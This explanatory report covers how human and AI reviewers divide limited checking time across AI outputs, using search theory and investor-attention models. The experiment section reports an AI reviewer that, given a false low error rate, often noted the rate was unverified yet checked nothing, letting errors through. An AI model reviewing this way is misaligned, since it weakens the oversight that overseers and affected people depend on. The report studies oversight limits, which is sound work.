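# How human reviewers divide their attention across large volumes of AI output

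## What is the reviewer's task, and why can't every output be read closely?

In human review of AI output, a person checks an AI system's work before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may be a programmer reading code that a model wrote, a doctor reading a drafted reply to a patient, or an operator approving a step that a software agent has proposed. AI systems can produce far more than these people can read closely, so reviewers ration their attention and miss some errors. Research in two other fields bears on this problem. Psychologists have long studied how people search for rare faults, and economists have modeled how investors cope with more news than they can follow.

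In this report, a *case* is one AI output that a person may check, such as a letter, a code change or a proposed action. *Scrutiny* is the time and effort a reviewer spends on a case. *Coverage* is the share of cases that a reviewer looks at, however briefly.

### Three settings

In software, a coding agent (an AI system that edits a program after a short instruction) submits a set of changes, and a developer reads them before they join the main version of the program. Each set of changes is one case and may run from a single line to several thousand. Automatic tests catch some faults first, so the developer looks mainly for problems the tests do not cover, such as a wrong assumption about the data or a deleted security check.

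The second setting is drafted letters, where much of the evidence comes from medicine. Many patients in the United States write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems now have a language model draft the replies. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as moving from decision-maker to reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises the draft. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* prints a 103-word draft to a patient whose knee had improved but whose elbow hurt. The draft included the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy and a note that no test results were available yet. The physician instead sent a reply of 59 words. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians adopted few drafts and nearly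 always had to edit the ones they used.

In the third setting, an agent pauses for permission before it deletes a file or makes a payment. Each request is small, often a line or two on a screen, but the requests keep coming. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names decision fatigue as one result, where reviewers start approving by reflex, and notes that the volume of activity compounds as an organisation adds agents.

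### Why a person is there at all

People review AI output partly because of liability. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, point out that the law treats generative AI tools as property, which cannot owe duties to anyone. Responsibility for a bad output therefore falls on people, most often on the organisation that deployed the tool. Organisations also need review to protect their reputations.

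The European Union is adding a requirement, in Article 14 of its AI Act, that providers design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

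Neither duty is in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service.

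Article 14 sets no general minimum for how many outputs a reviewer must open or how long to spend on each. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Everywhere else, the organisation has to work out how much reading counts as oversight. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so a team that reviews the output of an ordinary coding assistant usually does so for its own reasons.

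### Four choices

A reviewer with a full queue decides which cases to open, in what order, how long to spend on each, and what to check in it.

Deciding which outputs need attention can be a large part of the reviewer's work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 health professionals at a New York health system where the software drafted a reply to every incoming message. About 80% of those messages received no response, so most drafts were unnecessary, but someone still had to separate them from the rest. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts overall.

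The order in which reviewers read cases matters when the cases have deadlines. A patient asking for a COVID-19 antiviral has about five days from the first symptoms to start it, so even a perfect reply on the sixth day is of little use. Order also determines which cases reviewers read when they are already tired.

The choice of what to check is perhaps the least visible of the four. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real portal conversations, in which AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. These defects need different checks. A doctor can see at a glance that a draft is too long, but can find an inaccurate detail only by comparing the draft with the patient's record, and has to think of a missing question unprompted. A reviewer who opens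 the right draft in good time and spends five minutes improving its tone can still send it out with the wrong dose.

### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on governing AI output, writes the limit on review as an inequality. Let V be the number of cases that need review in some period, L the minutes a reviewer needs for one case at the depth the institution requires, and C the minutes available. Full review is possible only if

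V × L ≤ C.

The *coverage ratio* C/(VL) is the share of the required reading time that the institution has. It drops below one when the condition fails.

Naito divides L into three parts. The reviewer first works out what kind of statement a passage is, because a fact, an inference and a calculation each need a different test. The reviewer then judges the passage and finally responds to it, for example by writing a reasoned rejection or repairing the code. A more accurate model does little to shorten the first part, since general-purpose models can produce any kind of statement. It may increase the total work of responding, because people accept more of its output and must act on it. It may shorten the judging, though in Naito's view largely because people check less when errors are rare.

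Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. Its arithmetic is hard to dispute, because nobody can spend the same minute twice. The weak point is L, because someone has to decide how much depth a case requires, and an institution that wants the condition to hold can always decide that less depth is enough.

*Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that a primary care physician typically handles about 150 inbox messages in 1.5 hours a day, or about 36 seconds per message. Those messages don't include AI drafts. If each one came with a draft that took two minutes to check properly (an assumed figure), the physician would need 300 minutes but have only 90, so the coverage ratio would be 90/300, or 0.30.

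There are two pure ways of living with that shortfall:

- The doctor checks 45 drafts properly and never opens the other 105. Coverage is 30%.
- The doctor opens all 150 and gives each 36 seconds. Coverage is 100%, although the coverage ratio is still 0.30.

Reviewers who can't read every output closely usually skip some and skim others. Skimming is harder to detect, because a log that records only whether someone opened a case will show complete review. Some evidence suggests that shallow reading leads to worse decisions. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours allotted to each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

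More errors can get through review without any change in the number caught. Suppose there are V cases, each has probability p of containing an error, and review detects an error with probability d. On average, review catches Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). If 4% of the doctor's 150 daily drafts contain an error, there are six errors on an average day. Assume that a proper check always finds the error and that the doctor picks 45 drafts at random to check, so that d is 0.30. The doctor then catches 1.8 errors on average, and 4.2 go out. If the number of messages doubles to 300 and the doctor's review time stays the same, there are twelve errors on average and d falls to 0.15. The doctor still catches 1.8, but 10.2 go out. A clinic that judges the quality of its drafts by the errors its doctors report would notice no change.

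Hiring more reviewers raises C, which is enough for some queues. Naito expects that a hospital using AI to help diagnose its own patients may keep pace, since its caseload limits the volume. Patent offices, courts and journals have no such limit, because anyone may submit. If the load on such a queue grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3).

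Staff in some firms can also produce text faster than experts can review it. Tate and Yang describe staff who generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and pass it to an expert, who needs hours to correct it. They say the drafter used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. Some reviewers can't keep up and "let it go". This evidence comes from an industry panel and conversations with firms, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

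### Errors and how they are spread

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that contain an error. A *miss* is an error that a reviewer fails to notice in a case they have looked at. A *false alarm* occurs when a reviewer marks a sound case as faulty, which wastes someone's time. An *escaped error* is one still present when the case goes out. Escaped errors include all the errors in unopened cases, misses that nobody catches later, and errors that someone noticed but did not properly repair.

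PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, in which 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, a prevalence of 22%. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians submitted between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the participants did not sufficiently address the errors. The physicians received every draft, so lack of coverage cannot explain the result.

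How errors are spread over the cases also matters. A *category* is a group of cases that the reviewer treats alike, and a *salient category* is one that stands out because of a label, a warning, its position or its reputation.

A *shared fault* is one cause that produces errors in many cases of a category. If the drafting software reads doses from an outdated table, every letter about a certain drug will state the old dose, and a reviewer who spots the error once can correct them all. A *scattered error* shares no visible feature with other errors. If one letter gives the wrong appointment date and another confuses two patients' allergies, finding the first error doesn't help the reviewer find the second. An *inconsistent error* appears in some cases or runs but not in others that look the same. For example, two patients send the same request to renew a prescription, and the model drafts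 a correct reply to one but leaves a necessary blood test out of the other. A reviewer who read the correct reply first would reasonably trust the next. These categories can overlap, since a single broken component that fails one time in five is a shared fault that produces inconsistent errors.

### A running example

In an invented example, an office receives 1,000 AI outputs a day, and a filter flags 10 of them as doubtful. On average over many days, 30% of the flagged outputs and 1% of the other 990 contain an error.

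| Pile | Outputs | Error rate | Expected errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 30% | 3 | 23% |
| Unflagged | 990 | 1% | 9.9 | 77% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.29% | 12.9 | 100% |

A flagged output is 30 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so it makes sense to read those first. At two minutes each, the 10 flagged outputs take 20 minutes to read and contain three errors. In the same time, a reviewer reading randomly chosen unflagged outputs would find a tenth of an error on average. Yet a reviewer who reads the flagged outputs perfectly and then stops still misses 9.9 errors, more than three quarters of the total. Reading all 1,000 outputs would take 2,000 minutes, or over four eight-hour days for each day of output.

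If most of the 9.9 errors come from one shared fault, a reviewer may happen to find it by opening a few of the 990 unflagged outputs. If the errors are unrelated, the reviewer has to find each one separately, at a rate of about one per hundred outputs opened. How much time to spend on the 990 after the flagged pile depends on how much each extra minute of reading raises the chance of catching an error.

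## How should limited checking time be divided to catch the most errors?

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things with limited effort, gives a benchmark for how reviewers could divide their checking time. It began during World War II, when a US Navy research group wanted efficient ways to find hostile submarines. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in that group, wrote up the results in a confidential 1946 report and later published a reworked version of its chapter on dividing effort (Koopman, 1957). *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) lists later uses, including the searches for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the nuclear submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

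### From minutes to errors found

Suppose a case contains an error. In Koopman's model, V minutes of checking find it with probability

1 − e^(−V/k),

where k is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. If k is 5 minutes, then 5 minutes of checking find 63% of errors, 10 minutes find 86% and 15 minutes find 95%. Each minute adds less than the one before, since the reviewer has probably found the error already.

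*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the curve by dividing a search path into many short stretches, each with the same small, independent chance of revealing the target. For a reviewer, each stretch corresponds to a brief look at the text. If the reviewer takes N looks in V minutes, each with a chance V/(kN) of catching the error, the probability of missing it every time is (1 − V/(kN))^N. This approaches e^(−V/k) as the looks become shorter and more numerous.

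### Koopman's rule

Let case i contain an error with probability qᵢ, let that error cost cᵢ if it escapes, and let the reviewer spend Vᵢ minutes on the case. The reviewer has T minutes in all and wants to make the expected cost avoided,

Σ qᵢcᵢ(1 − e^(−Vᵢ/k)),

as large as possible. A little more time on case i then yields, per minute,

(qᵢcᵢ/k) e^(−Vᵢ/k).

If this yield is higher on one case than on another that is also getting time, the reviewer gains by moving time to it. The gains run out only when every case that gets time has the same yield, λ. A case whose yield is below λ even at the start should get no time. Solving for Vᵢ gives

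Vᵢ = k ln(qᵢcᵢ/(kλ)) if qᵢcᵢ/k > λ, and Vᵢ = 0 otherwise,

with λ set so that the times add up to T.

Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, describes the same solution as a procedure. The searcher starts where the yield is highest, then gradually lowers the minimum yield required to search a place until the budget runs out. If the budget is cut halfway through, the search is still the best possible, which suits a reviewer who may be called away. The searcher also searches the most likely places again before starting on new ones, and Richardson notes that such repetition is typical of optimal search.

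### The running example, solved

For the invented office, suppose k is 5 minutes for every output and all errors are equally serious. Checking one of the 10 flagged outputs, which have a 30% error rate, initially catches 0.3/5 = 0.06 errors per minute, compared with 0.01/5 = 0.002 for one of the 990 unflagged outputs.

With 100 minutes, the reviewer should spend 10 on each flagged output and none on the rest. This catches 3 × (1 − e^(−2)), or about 2.6, of the 12.9 expected errors. After those 10 minutes, checking a flagged output still catches 0.008 errors per minute, four times the rate for an unflagged output that hasn't been checked. The rate falls to 0.002 only after 5 × ln 30, or about 17, minutes on each flagged output. So although the 990 unflagged outputs contain 77% of the expected errors, the reviewer should check them only if there are more than about 170 minutes available.

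| Minutes available | Minutes per flagged output | Minutes per unflagged output | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| 170 | 17 | 0 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| 480 | 17.3 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| 2,000 | 18.8 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

Divisions that look fairer catch fewer errors. Spreading the 100 minutes evenly over all 1,000 outputs gives each one six seconds and catches about 0.26 errors. Dividing the time in proportion to the number of errors in each pile, with 23 minutes for the flagged pile and 77 for the rest, catches about 1.3, half as many as the best division.

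With 100 minutes, the reviewer catches as many errors as possible by opening 1% of the outputs and ignoring the pile with most of the errors. Ignoring scattered errors can therefore be the best use of limited time, and doesn't by itself prove a bias toward the salient category, though it may look like one. To show bias, a study would have to establish that the reviewer could have caught more errors, or more serious ones, by spending some of the time elsewhere. That requires estimates of the error rates, how serious the errors are and how long it takes to find one.

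Even the best division of checking time can miss too many errors. This office sends out ten errors a day, and increasing checking from 170 minutes to a full eight-hour day would catch only 0.6 more. An office that can't accept that many errors has to add much more checking time, make checking faster or get better outputs.

### When the unflagged pile should come first

The rule ranks errors by probability times harm, so a rare error can outrank a common one if it does more harm. Suppose an error in an unflagged output does C times as much harm as one in a flagged output, and the reviewer has 100 minutes. All the time should still go to the flagged outputs if C is below about 4. At C = 10, the flagged outputs should get 55 minutes and the unflagged ones 45. Above about 31, all the time should go to the unflagged outputs. A filter that flags clumsy wording could easily produce such a case if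 the wrong doses are in the letters it lets through.

Cost may not be enough to set the review order either. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, how much harm would follow and what the review costs. In its test on public data, with a review budget of 20%, this ranking nearly tied with one based on risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, but that advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

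The best division of time also changes when errors share a cause. Suppose all 9.9 expected errors in the unflagged pile come from one outdated table, so a reviewer who finds one can fix them all. Checking that pile then corrects about 0.02 errors per minute at the start, ten times as many as before. The reviewer should switch to it after spending about 55 of the 100 available minutes on the flagged outputs. Even when there is too little time to justify looking for scattered errors in a pile, it can be worth checking that pile for a suspected shared fault.

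Faster checking has a similar effect. If each unflagged letter came with a link to the record behind every figure, and k for those letters fell from 5 minutes to 1, they would be worth checking once the budget passed 90 minutes.

### How much checking pays

Koopman's rule divides a fixed budget and doesn't tell an organisation how large the budget should be. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper by an independent researcher, lets the reviewer check each draft for as long as checking pays. A minute of checking costs one minute, repairing a found error costs R minutes, and an escaped error costs someone c minutes later on. Each find therefore saves c − R minutes. Checking a draft pays only if its error rate q is above

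q† = k/(c − R),

and the best checking time is k ln(q/q†). With k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 (an escaped error that takes ten hours to undo), the break-even rate q† is about 0.85%.

With these numbers, reviewers in the running example should spend about 18 minutes on each flagged output and 50 seconds on each unflagged one, or roughly 1,000 minutes a day in total. About 8.5 of the 12.9 errors would still escape, because finding them would take more time than it would save. If an escaped error lost the office less than 510 minutes, the unflagged outputs would not be worth checking at all, however many reviewers the office employed.

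Lijo finds that a better model can save reviewers time without reducing the share of drafts released with an error. After the best length of checking, a draft's remaining chance of error is q × e^(−V/k), which equals q† regardless of the model's original error rate q, as long as q is above q†. If a new model cuts the error rate from 30% to 3%, the reviewer saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the share released with an error stays at 0.85%. That share falls only when the model's error rate drops below q† and checking stops altogether.

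The result depends on reviewers spending less time checking as the model improves. In an office with a fixed 100 minutes, halving every error rate would not change how the time is divided, and would halve escaped errors from 10.3 to about 5.2. Whether a better model leads to fewer escaped errors therefore depends partly on whether managers keep the saved minutes in review.

Over-trust means believing that the error rate is lower than it is. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes a draft's error rate is 3% when it is 30% checks for about 6 minutes instead of the optimal 18, and the chance that an error escapes rises tenfold, to 8.5%. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the additional errors waste about 46 minutes later, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Distrust wastes less time, about 7 minutes for a reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten.

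People who work faster and make more mistakes with AI may trust it too much, but they may also have little at stake. Lijo re-analyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 took 26 to 31 minutes, and 60% to 71% of them reached the right answer. Those without it took 38 minutes, and 84.5% were right. Lijo points out that people who knew the error rate would also check little if a wrong answer mattered little to them, and that the published data can't separate the two explanations.

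### An experiment on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of the model on Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic. Claude reviewed short financial briefs that another AI model had drafted, each with nine figures about three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Claude could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every figure saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

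When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it rarely checked only part of a draft. In 96% of 120 reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At a stated rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews. It checked every line in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all reviews at 10% or higher. Partial checking had some value in this task, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, but Lijo estimates that the reviewer lost only a few minutes per draft by not using it.

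In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but the instructions gave the error rate as 3%. The reviewing model made no lookup in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model made at least one lookup in every review and no wrong figure got through. Under the stated time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in escaped errors. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

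The experiment is not evidence about people, because it tested one model on one kind of task and its instructions stated every cost, whereas human reviewers rarely know these costs. It is relevant to organisations that use one AI system to check another, since a wrong number in the instructions was enough to stop most of the checking.

### How far the assumptions hold

A reviewer's beliefs about error rates may be wrong. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, proves that the best plan for finding a lost object, given the searcher's beliefs, can have a lower true chance of success than another plan. No method avoids this, because always choosing the truly best plan would require knowing where the object is. Hong adds that nobody can learn the true odds by repetition, because a lost submarine or aircraft doesn't go missing again under identical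 conditions. Reviewers have a better chance of learning the true error rates, because similar outputs arrive every day.

In the running example, spending all 100 minutes on the flagged pile remains the best division until the error rate of the unflagged pile exceeds about 4%, four times the assumed 1%. Even if the true rate were 10%, the best division would catch only 0.3 more errors than checking the flagged pile alone. Underestimating the rate matters far more when deciding how much to check in total. At 10%, about 99 unflagged errors would go out each day instead of 9.9, and under Lijo's formula every unflagged output should get 12 minutes of checking.

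To learn the error rate in the pile that the rule neglects, a reviewer has to check some of that pile, and one who never does may never discover a mistake about its rate. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 checked drafts without a single error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.85%. Ye and Lyu (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a checking budget when each check also improves the estimate of where to look next.

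The exponential detection curve suits a searcher who looks at random. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, accepts it for many military searches but sees definite drawbacks elsewhere, and extends Koopman's rule to other curves. A reviewer who reads from top to bottom and finds any error within 10 minutes would finish the flagged pile in 100 minutes and start on the rest 70 minutes earlier than under the exponential curve.

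The curve also overstates the value of very short looks, since in practice a reviewer spends the first six seconds still working out what the output is about. If reviewers need one minute to understand each output before they can find any errors, they should leave the unflagged pile until about 209 minutes.

Lijo's results also depend on the detection curve. With two other curves, the escape rate no longer stayed constant as the model improved, although over-trust never made the work slower or better. The AI reviewer could also search exhaustively. Nine lookups exposed every planted error, so none escaped wherever it checked in full.

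The rule assumes one error per case, but a long report can contain several, and a reviewer who repairs one may stop there. If the errors are independent and the reviewer keeps reading, the rule still works with the expected number of errors in place of the probability of one. Length is a harder problem. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a reviewer who can check only some of the claims in an output that is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims. To be at least 80% sure that an output that passes is sound, the reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. When a longer text contains only a few errors, the checking required, k, grows roughly with length, so reviewing a long output catches fewer errors per minute than reviewing a short one with the same chance of being wrong. A reviewer who follows the rule would leave the longest outputs until last,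 even though a single mistake in them may be the hardest for anyone else to find.

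## Why does limited attention lead people to learn about categories first?

In its basic form, Koopman's rule treats every case separately, so a reviewer learns nothing about one letter by checking another. But many cases have something in common, and a fact about a whole group can be more useful than a fact about one member. Investors face the same choice, because some news concerns a single company and some, such as a jump in the oil price, concerns an entire industry. Peng and Xiong (2005), in *Investor Attention, Overconfidence and Category Learning*, modeled an investor who can't follow all of it. The investor learns about the market and its industries before individual firms, and ignores firm-specific news when attention is very limited. The investor does this without any bias or laziness, so the model is a natural starting point for asking whether reviewers do the same.

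### What the investor wants to know

The model has m sectors, such as industries or countries, each with n firms. In every period, firm j of sector i pays its owners

dᵢⱼ = h + fᵢ + gᵢⱼ.

The market factor h is the same for all firms, the sector factor fᵢ is the same for all firms in a sector, and the firm factor gᵢⱼ is specific to one firm. For an airline, h might reflect the state of the economy, f the price of jet fuel, and g a strike by its pilots. The factors vary independently, each with a normal (bell-curve) distribution that the investor knows.

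The investor can study next period's factors in advance but has only κ units of attention to divide among them. Peng and Xiong treat each factor as a separate subject, like English and mathematics at school, so the investor learns nothing about one factor by studying another.

The investor owns shares in every firm and uses the forecast to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. Only the sum of all the payoffs matters for that decision. Peng and Xiong prove that, given a standard form of risk aversion, the investor should divide attention to minimize the expected squared error in forecasting that sum. They accept that in a richer model an investor might buy fewer stocks and learn more about each.

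### Measuring attention by entropy

Peng and Xiong measure attention by the uncertainty it removes, using *entropy*, a measure from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, because one yes-or-no answer settles it, and a random draw from eight cards has three bits. For a normally distributed quantity with variance σ², entropy is

½ ln σ² + a constant.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

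This way of limiting attention comes from *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003). Sims assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel that carries a finite amount of information. *Rational inattention* is the theory that people direct their limited attention to where they expect it to be most valuable.

In Peng and Xiong's model, the information gained by studying a factor is the drop in its entropy, ½ ln(σ²/ω²), where ω² is the variance that remains. They assume that x units of attention bring ½θx nats, where θ is the investor's efficiency in processing information. It follows that

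ω² = σ²e^(−θx).

If θ is 1, one unit of attention removes 63% of a factor's variance, and the next unit removes 63% of what is left. Koopman's curve for finding an error has the same shape.

Entropy doesn't depend on how vivid or dull the news is. This investor pays attention to a headline only if the factor behind it adds a lot of uncertainty to the portfolio. The model therefore leaves out the labels, warnings and screen positions that can make a category stand out to a reviewer.

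### Ten firms and one sector

A small case shows why the category comes first. Take one sector with ten firms and no market factor, let every factor have a variance of 1, and set θ to 1. The sum of the payoffs is then

10f + g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀,

and its variance is 100 + 10 = 110.

The sector factor contributes 100 to the variance because the investor holds all ten firms. A mistake about the sector shifts all ten forecasts in the same direction, which makes the error in the total ten times as large and its variance 100 times as large. Mistakes about the individual firms partly cancel out, so together they add only 10. A reviewer's mistakes may or may not add up in this way.

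If the investor gives F units of attention to the sector and Gⱼ to firm j, the remaining variance is

100e^(−F) + e^(−G₁) + … + e^(−G₁₀).

At the start, attention to the sector reduces the variance 100 times as fast as attention to a firm. After the sector has received F units of attention, its yield is 100e^(−F), which falls to 1 when F reaches ln 100, or about 4.6. Until then, the investor should give the firms no attention. From then on, all eleven factors have the same yield, and the investor should split each further unit evenly among them. The model's first-order conditions thus require equal yields, as Koopman's rule does.

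| Units of attention | To the sector | To each firm | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 23.5 |
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

With 4.6 units, the investor removes 90% of the variance without learning anything about any particular firm. Spreading the same 4.6 units over the ten firms would leave a variance of 106.3.

The sector gets attention first, but it doesn't always get the most. An investor with 20 units of attention, for example, spends 14 on the firms. The order can also reverse, because the sector comes first only if n²σ_f² exceeds σ_g², where σ_f² and σ_g² are the variances of the sector and firm factors. With ten firms, they come first once the typical surprise about a firm is more than ten times as large as that about the sector. By the same reasoning, the investor would study a single firm with a variance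 of 400 before anything else, but only if they knew in advance which firm it was.

### The threshold with a market factor

Peng and Xiong's Proposition 1 covers many sectors and adds the market factor, with variance σ_h². If m²σ_h² > σ_f² and n²σ_f² > σ_g², the market factor gets at least as much attention as any sector, and a sector at least as much as any firm. Firms get no attention at all if

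κ < (m/φθ) ln(n²σ_f²/σ_g²),

where φ measures overconfidence and equals 1 for an unbiased investor.

This condition is sufficient, but it is not the exact limit. The proof in the appendix uses the fact that none of the m equally treated sectors can get more than 1/m of the investor's attention. It doesn't subtract the attention that the market factor takes first. Solving the first-order conditions with the market factor included raises the limit by

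ln(m²n²σ_h²/σ_g²)/(φθ).

For ten sectors of ten firms each, with equal variances and φ and θ set to 1, the published threshold is 46.1 units and the exact threshold is 55.3. An investor with 50 units would still ignore all 100 firms' own news, although the proposition doesn't cover that case. The published threshold is exact when there is no market factor, as in the ten-firm example.

Higher efficiency (θ) lowers these thresholds, and doubling it halves the attention the investor needs before turning to individual firms. Peng and Xiong suggest that θ is higher where companies disclose more, analysts cover them more closely or their business is simpler. They argue that information technology has lowered the thresholds over time, and cite a finding by Campbell and colleagues that the average correlation between US stocks fell from 0.28 in the early 1960s to 0.08 in 1997. The fall fits the model,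 but it is weak evidence about attention because so much else changed in those decades.

### What overconfidence adds

Investors learn about categories first even without overconfidence, which Peng and Xiong add to explain stock prices. An investor with φ = 2 believes that every signal contains twice as much information as it does. In the ten-firm example, this investor turns to individual firms after only 2.3 units of attention, believing that 1% of the sector's variance remains when about 11% does. The investor also *overreacts*, changing beliefs too much in response to each signal, including its noise.

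Since the overreaction is to news about the sector, it moves all ten stocks together. Peng and Xiong use the term excess comovement for returns that are more closely correlated than the payoffs behind them. In the example, any two firms' payoffs have a correlation of 0.5. If the investor devotes half a unit of attention to the sector and none to individual firms, and discounts the future at 5% per period, the paper's formulas give a correlation between the two stocks' returns of about 0.63 when φ is 2. When φ is 1, the correlation is 0.49, so learning about the category is not enough by itself to produce excess comovement.

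The proof also covers only investors who learn fairly little about each factor. With φ = 2 and a 5% discount rate, it holds only if studying a factor removes at most 41% of that factor's variance. In the ten-firm example, an investor removes much more than 41% of the sector's variance before studying any firm, so the proof doesn't apply to an investor who studies both the sector and individual firms.

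Some market data fit the prediction. Peng and Xiong cite work by Shiller, who found that British and American stock prices moved together more than the two countries' dividends could explain. But it is hard to show that attention and overconfidence are responsible. As Chen, An and colleagues point out, the things that attract investors' attention or boost their confidence, such as headlines and past returns, usually also carry real information about companies.

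### The dot-com names

Peng and Xiong's main example is the more than 100 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that these companies' stocks earned about 74% more than expected over the ten days around when each name change was announced. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet.

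This is good evidence that buyers weren't checking individual firms. The evidence fits the formal model less well, because Peng and Xiong's investor knows which sector each firm belongs to, and a new name changes none of the factors. Overreaction should also reverse eventually, but Cooper and colleagues found no later fall in the stocks. Buyers seem to have put these firms in the wrong category, which is closer to models where people can think only in broad groups.

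### When categories are coarse from the start

Peng and Xiong model an investor who understands every firm's place in the market and lacks only the time to study them all. In *Thinking Through Categories*, Mullainathan (2002) instead models a decision-maker who looks at all the evidence, picks the most likely category, and predicts as if that choice were certain.

His example is a boss who judges an employee by a series of projects. Suppose, for illustration, that good employees succeed 80% of the time, average ones 50% and bad ones 20%. Before seeing any results, the boss thinks the employee has a 25% chance of being good, a 50% chance of being average and a 25% chance of being bad. The table compares two forecasts for the next project after a run of successes.

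| Successes in a row | Forecast weighing all three types | Forecast from the likeliest type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 80% |

After one success, the boss who picks a category underreacts, because "average" is still the best guess. After the second, the boss switches to "good" and the forecast rises too much. *Categorization and Learning from Financial Information* is one experimental test of this pattern.

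 That 2021 paper found category-based beliefs for some types of stock category and not for others.

Mullainathan's decision-maker can also go wrong with complete information. Suppose a firm earns three quarters of its income in an industry with a 20% chance of a good year and one quarter in an industry with a 90% chance. The firm's chance of a good year is 37.5%, but an investor who classifies it by its larger industry predicts 20%. That investor also reacts too strongly to news about the larger industry and ignores news about the smaller one.

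In *Style Investing*, Barberis and Shleifer (2003) study investors who sort assets into styles, such as growth or technology stocks, and move money between styles according to recent performance. As a result, assets in the same style move together too much, and assets in different styles too little. Moving an asset to a new style raises its correlation with that style.

Changes in a stock index's membership offer a test because they change a stock's category without changing its business. In *Comovement*, Barberis, Shleifer and Wurgler (2002) found that stocks moved more closely with an index after joining it and less closely with stocks outside it, and that the reverse happened when stocks left. Peng and Xiong's model doesn't predict this, since its categories come from the payoffs. But the finding doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because joining an index also changes who buys the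 stock.

### What happens to rare cases

Peng and Xiong's investor gives little attention to a rare kind of firm because little money depends on it. Their model assumes sectors of equal size, but the calculation also works for unequal ones. If a two-firm sector is added alongside the ten-firm sector in the example, the two sector factors have weights of 4 and 100, and the first 3.2 units of attention all go to the larger sector. An investor who gives the small sector no attention uses its long-run average as the forecast and, unless overconfident, knows how uncertain that forecast is.

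The boss in Mullainathan's example is wrong about rare types in a different way. If only 5% of employees are good and 5% are bad, it takes seven successes in a row, instead of two, before "good" becomes the most likely category. After six, the boss still predicts a 50% chance of success, although weighing all the types would give about 65%. The boss has looked at every result and has no doubts about the forecast. Style investors treat an unusual firm like the other firms in its style.

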